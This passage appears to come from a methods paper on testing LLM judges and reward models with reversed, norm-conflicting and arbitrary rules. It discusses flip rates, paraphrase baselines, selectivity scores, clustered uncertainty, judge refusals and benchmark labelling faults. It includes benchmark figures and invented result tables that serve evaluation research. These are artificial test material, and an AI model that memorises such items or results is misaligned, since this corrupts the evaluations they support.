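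The choice of measure affects the reported score. Bagaria and colleagues tested a medical judge on 493 pairs, each with one response that satisfied a rubric and one that violated it. The judge had an accuracy of 60%, a flip rate of 56% and a both-correct rate of 38%. Readers can calculate all three rates if a paper publishes the counts behind $b$ and $w$.

A flip rate needs a baseline, and a repeat run with the same rule provides only part of it, because a new rule differs in wording as well as meaning, and wording alone can change a verdict. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of wording in *JudgeSense*, using 880 items and 25 judges. Each judge received every item under two instructions intended to have the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and then received both instructions again unchanged.

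Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did. The difference was 3.4 percentage points when judges had to choose the more relevant passage, 4.5 when they had to choose the better response, 5.7 when they judged factual accuracy, and 18.1 when they rated coherence on a five-point scale. Collapsing the five ratings to high and low reduced the coherence difference to 7.4 points, so flip rates aren't directly comparable between tests with different numbers of possible verdicts.

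One judge, Llama 4 Scout, changed about 15% of its verdicts on which response was better when only the wording of the instructions changed, and 6% when the same prompt was repeated. A flip rate of 15% under a reversed rule would therefore be no evidence that this judge had responded to the reversed meaning. The right comparison is the flip rate under a paraphrase of each rule. The paraphrases also need checking. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to compare the instructions' structure, but no independent reviewer judged whether each pair asks the same question.

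### A score of zero for always and never

A model that uses a rule everywhere can score well on a test that contains only cases where the rule applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of situations to test chat assistants that remember a user's preferences. In one part of the benchmark, the assistant picks one of four fixed replies, which is close to what a judge does.

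The preference, the request and the replies stay the same within a pair, and only the circumstances change. In one example, the user's remembered preference is for pour-over coffee from a single origin, and the user wants to know what to buy at a market stall. With plenty of credit on the user's wristband, the preference should guide the answer. When the credit covers only the self-serve urn, it shouldn't. If $U^+$ is the rate at which a model uses the preference where it fits and $U^-$ the rate where it doesn't, the score is

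$$\Delta = U^+ - U^-$$

Lu and colleagues call this selectivity. Always using the preference gives $100 - 100 = 0$ and never using it gives $0 - 0 = 0$. Four of the eight models scored as follows, with small differences from rounding:

| Model | $U^+$ | $U^-$ | Selectivity | Right in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 64.9 | 66.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 56.6 | 58.4% |
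| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 56.0 | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 17.7 | 23.6% |

A test with only situations where the preference fits would have put Gemini 3.5 Flash first of the eight models and made Grok 4.6 look as good as GLM-5.3. But Grok 4.6 used the preference in most of the situations where it should have set it aside.

Selectivity is the same quantity as $b - w$ for reversal pairs. It subtracts the pairs on which the model got both situations backwards. The both-correct rate, in the last column, doesn't subtract them, so it is slightly higher. For Grok 4.6 the difference is 5.9 points, so it used the preference only in the wrong situation on at least 5.9% of pairs. Selectivity has its own weakness, because it counts a reply on an unrelated topic as not using the preference, while the both-correct rate counts it as a failure.

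An evaluator needs both $U^+$ and $U^-$ to interpret a change. When Lu and colleagues added an instruction that a preference can be true without applying, Claude Opus 5's $U^-$ fell from 11.5% to 3.6%. But $U^+$ also fell for seven of the eight models, so part of the improvement came from the models using preferences less often overall.

As a control, removing the situation leaves almost nothing to distinguish the two halves of a pair. This reduced selectivity to between −0.7 and 1.4 for the five models tested this way, which confirms that the situations produced the scores, not a flaw in the replies.

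The same models did worse when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Both written answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues kept. The two tasks are scored differently, so the drop can't be measured precisely. Still, choosing answers well is weak evidence that a model would follow the same rule when writing its own.

### Counting rules instead of pairs

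Suppose a test has five rules with 200 pairs each, and a model scores 95%, 93%, 90%, 40% and 30% on them. The average is 69.6%. If the evaluator treats the results as 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points. But the evaluator wants to know how the model handles rules it hasn't seen, and the test contains only five rules. Their scores have a standard deviation of 31.8 points, so the standard error of the average is $31.8/\sqrt{5}$, or 14.2. With only five scores, the 95% margin of error is 2.78 standard errors, or about 40 points. The test shows little except that the model's average accuracy on such rules is probably above 30%.

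Pairs that share a rule tend to succeed or fail together. If each rule has $m$ pairs and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then $n$ pairs carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

*PairPref* gives an idea of how large $\rho$ can be. Its 1,227 pairs share 45 preferences, so Lu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole preferences. For Claude Opus 5, the 95% interval for selectivity runs from 58.2 to 70.6, or about 6 points either side. If the pairs were independent, the margin would be roughly 3 points either side. By that comparison, the 1,227 pairs carry about as much information as 260 independent ones, and $\rho$ is about 0.14.

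With the same $\rho$, five rules with 200 pairs each give about as much information as 35 independent pairs, and doubling the number of pairs per rule adds the equivalent of less than one more. A hundred rules with ten pairs each give about as much as 440. Both tests use 1,000 verdicts, so anyone with a fixed budget should use it to test more rules rather than more pairs per rule.

The estimates of $r$ from Preference Bench have this problem in its extreme form, because they depend on a single request for bad examples. For Prometheus-2, the sampling error over the pairs is only about ±0.03, but it is unknown how much the estimate would change with another inverted rule, or even another wording of the same one.

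The 250 relevance items in *JudgeSense* come from only 50 search topics, yet when Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled topics instead of items, no interval on any task widened by more than 0.002. Grouping the 25 judges by developer had a much larger effect, making the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. The judges come from eight developers, one of which supplied seven, and related models tend to share weaknesses. With the larger errors, the data on preference and relevance no longer established that rewording caused a loss of more than two points, the smallest effect the researchers considered important. Evaluators need to account for shared developers when they make a claim about reward models in general, but not when the claim is about a single model.

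### When the judge refuses

A judge may decline to give a verdict, and norm-conflicting rules make this more likely. Suppose that on 100 pairs under such a rule, a judge follows the rule on 45, gives its default verdict on 15 and refuses the other 40. Its accuracy is 75% if the refusals are dropped and 45% if they count as failures. If the judge had been forced to answer, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%, so an evaluator who publishes only the 75% hides most of the uncertainty.

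In *JudgeSense*, the relevance items are passages about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of them, Claude Opus 4.7 about 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 none. Of 1,000 calls to Sonnet, 583 produced a verdict, 249 ended in a refusal and 168 returned text that the scoring program couldn't interpret. Counting the refusals as formatting failures would give a failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate among the calls Sonnet answered was 22.4%.

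Bellibatlu and colleagues also recorded pairs on which the judge answered under one wording and refused under the other. Discarding these pairs hides the effect of wording on whether the judge answers. Because 130 pairs were incomplete, the researchers could place Sonnet's agreement across wordings only between 0.486 and 0.746.

A judge model's refusals can go unnoticed for a long time. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to judge a Brazilian-Portuguese language model. Claude refused to score two of the six items in the benchmark's safety category, whatever the response was. The provider's software returns a refusal as a normal reply rather than an error, so the scoring program averaged the other four items. The same thing had happened in all eight earlier sets of results from this benchmark, and none of the reports had mentioned it.

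The judge's refusals affected all six models equally, so they didn't favour any of them. But the safety score no longer covered two of the prompts sensitive enough to trigger a refusal, and it was based on four items. Menezes and colleagues' model averaged 9.00 in that category and a competitor averaged 9.75, a total difference of three points across the four items. The researchers now print the number of scored items beside each average and recommend recording the judge's refusals for every item.

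Their case also shows why a refusal under an unusual rule doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Claude refused those two items regardless of the response, so the prompt probably triggered the refusals. An evaluator can check by counting refusals on the same pairs with no rule and with an unrelated rule. If a model refuses 2% of pairs without a rule, 3% with an unrelated rule and 40% under the inverted one, the inverted rule very probably caused most of the refusals. That would mean the model responded to the rule's text without applying the rule.

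### Faults that look like findings

Before interpreting a score, an evaluator should find out what score a program with no understanding of the items would get. Bellibatlu and colleagues learned this while rebuilding *JudgeSense*, after they withdrew its first version. Their software assigned pairs of instruction wordings to the items in a fixed rotation, and the items alternated between correct and incorrect answers. The two cycles coincided, so a program could identify the correct answer every time from the pair of wordings alone. The labels, sources and summary statistics all looked normal.

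A reversal test can easily have the same fault. If the software writes the rule for response A first and the rule for response B second, and also alternates between two prompt templates, the template predicts the answer. Shuffling the templates separately for each rule prevents this.

In the same rebuild, some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels. A judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been wrong on nearly half of the items about the better response. The contradictory labels lower $a$ in the accuracy formula for every model, and a reader can't tell from the scores whether the labels or a difficult test caused the drop.

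The withdrawn version had a fault that is especially relevant to inverted rules. One instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so "NO" meant that the response was accurate, while in the other instructions "YES" meant that. The scoring program compared the raw answers, so a judge that answered both questions correctly appeared to change its verdict. The fault was revealed by an apparent flip rate that was nearly identical for every judge. Models differ, so when they all fail an inverted rule at almost the same rate, the evaluator should suspect the labels first.

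Bellibatlu and colleagues published the scores of such programs on the released benchmark. Always answering "A" gets 50.0% on both tasks that compare two texts. Choosing the longer text gets 48.2% on one and 50.8% on the other, and choosing the passage that shares more words with the query gets 54.0%. That last score has an interval of 47.8% to 60.0%, so matching words may still give a small advantage.

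### One suite with all three kinds of rule

Suppose an evaluator writes 120 rules, with ten response pairs for each. Forty rules are norm-coincident and ask for things like clarity, 40 are norm-conflicting and make harmless requests such as rudeness or padding, and 40 are arbitrary and concern features that a program can check. The evaluator runs every pair in both orders with no rule, with an unrelated rule and with the intended rule. In a separate call, the evaluator has the model identify which response has the feature the rule mentions.

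Suppose also that the default agreement rates are 95%, 5% and 50%. The table gives invented results for four models. The fourth column shows how often each model identified the right feature on the norm-conflicting and arbitrary pairs.

| Norm-coincident | Norm-conflicting | Arbitrary | Identifies the feature | Diagnosis | Claim the result permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 91% | 92% | 95% | Reads the rules | It applies new rules of all three kinds to pairs like these. |
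| 95% | 6% | 51% | 94% | Uses its default | Its verdicts on these pairs hardly depend on the rule, though it can detect what the rules ask for. |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 95% | Overrides some rules | It applies rules that its default leaves open, but not harmless rules that oppose the default. |
| 94% | 9% | 52% | 56% | Lacks the ability | It can't apply these rules. Whether it reads them is unknown. |

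With ten pairs per rule and the $\rho$ from *PairPref*, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 to 7 points, which is small compared with the differences that distinguish the diagnoses. The norm-coincident scores are within a point of each other, so they would not have distinguished any of the models. Averaging all three columns would not distinguish the model that uses its default from the one that lacks the ability, because both average about 51%.

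The estimate of $r$ from the norm-coincident and norm-conflicting scores is 0.97 for the model that reads the rules. It is between 0.01 and 0.06 for the other three, too close to distinguish them. The tests with arbitrary rules show that the third model does read some rules, and the detection question shows that the fourth couldn't have applied the rules even if it read them.

A model that uses the rules but applies them poorly would produce different scores, perhaps 57%, 55% and 54%. The formula gives an $r$ of 0.98 and an $a$ of about 0.56. This model's accuracy is low, but a developer might raise it with more training or by letting the model reason before the verdict. The model that uses its default still needs to learn to use the rule at all.

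"Overrides" is the least certain of the four diagnoses. The model may have misread only the inverted rules, which the evaluator can check by asking it which reply each rule favours. Even if it read them correctly, the result isn't evidence of safety. A model that scores rude replies low even when a rule favours them might still reward instructions for poisoning a neighbour if a rule favoured those, and the suite doesn't test this because it contains no such rule.

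Results for real models will often fall between the rows. A score of 48% on the norm-conflicting rules could mean that the model follows half of them nearly always and the rest almost never, or that it follows each of them about half the time. The first would suggest that the model's default overrides only some rules, perhaps those that favor rudeness but not those that favor padding. The second would suggest that the default competes with every rule. The 40 separate scores can be used to roughly distinguish these cases, since ten pairs are enough to tell 5% from 95% but not 40% from 60%. Refusals belong in a separate column.

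The evaluator should decide what counts as high or low before seeing any results. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they chose two of their four thresholds for judging whether a task is useful after the accuracies were available, so they treat those two checks as descriptive only.

Of the published results, those for Llama 3 Instruct (8B) come closest to the pattern for overriding, if the ambiguous pairs are used in place of the arbitrary rules. The model usually followed ordinary criteria and almost never followed the one request for bad examples. Its scores don't establish why, because Pitis and colleagues didn't ask it which answer the request favoured.
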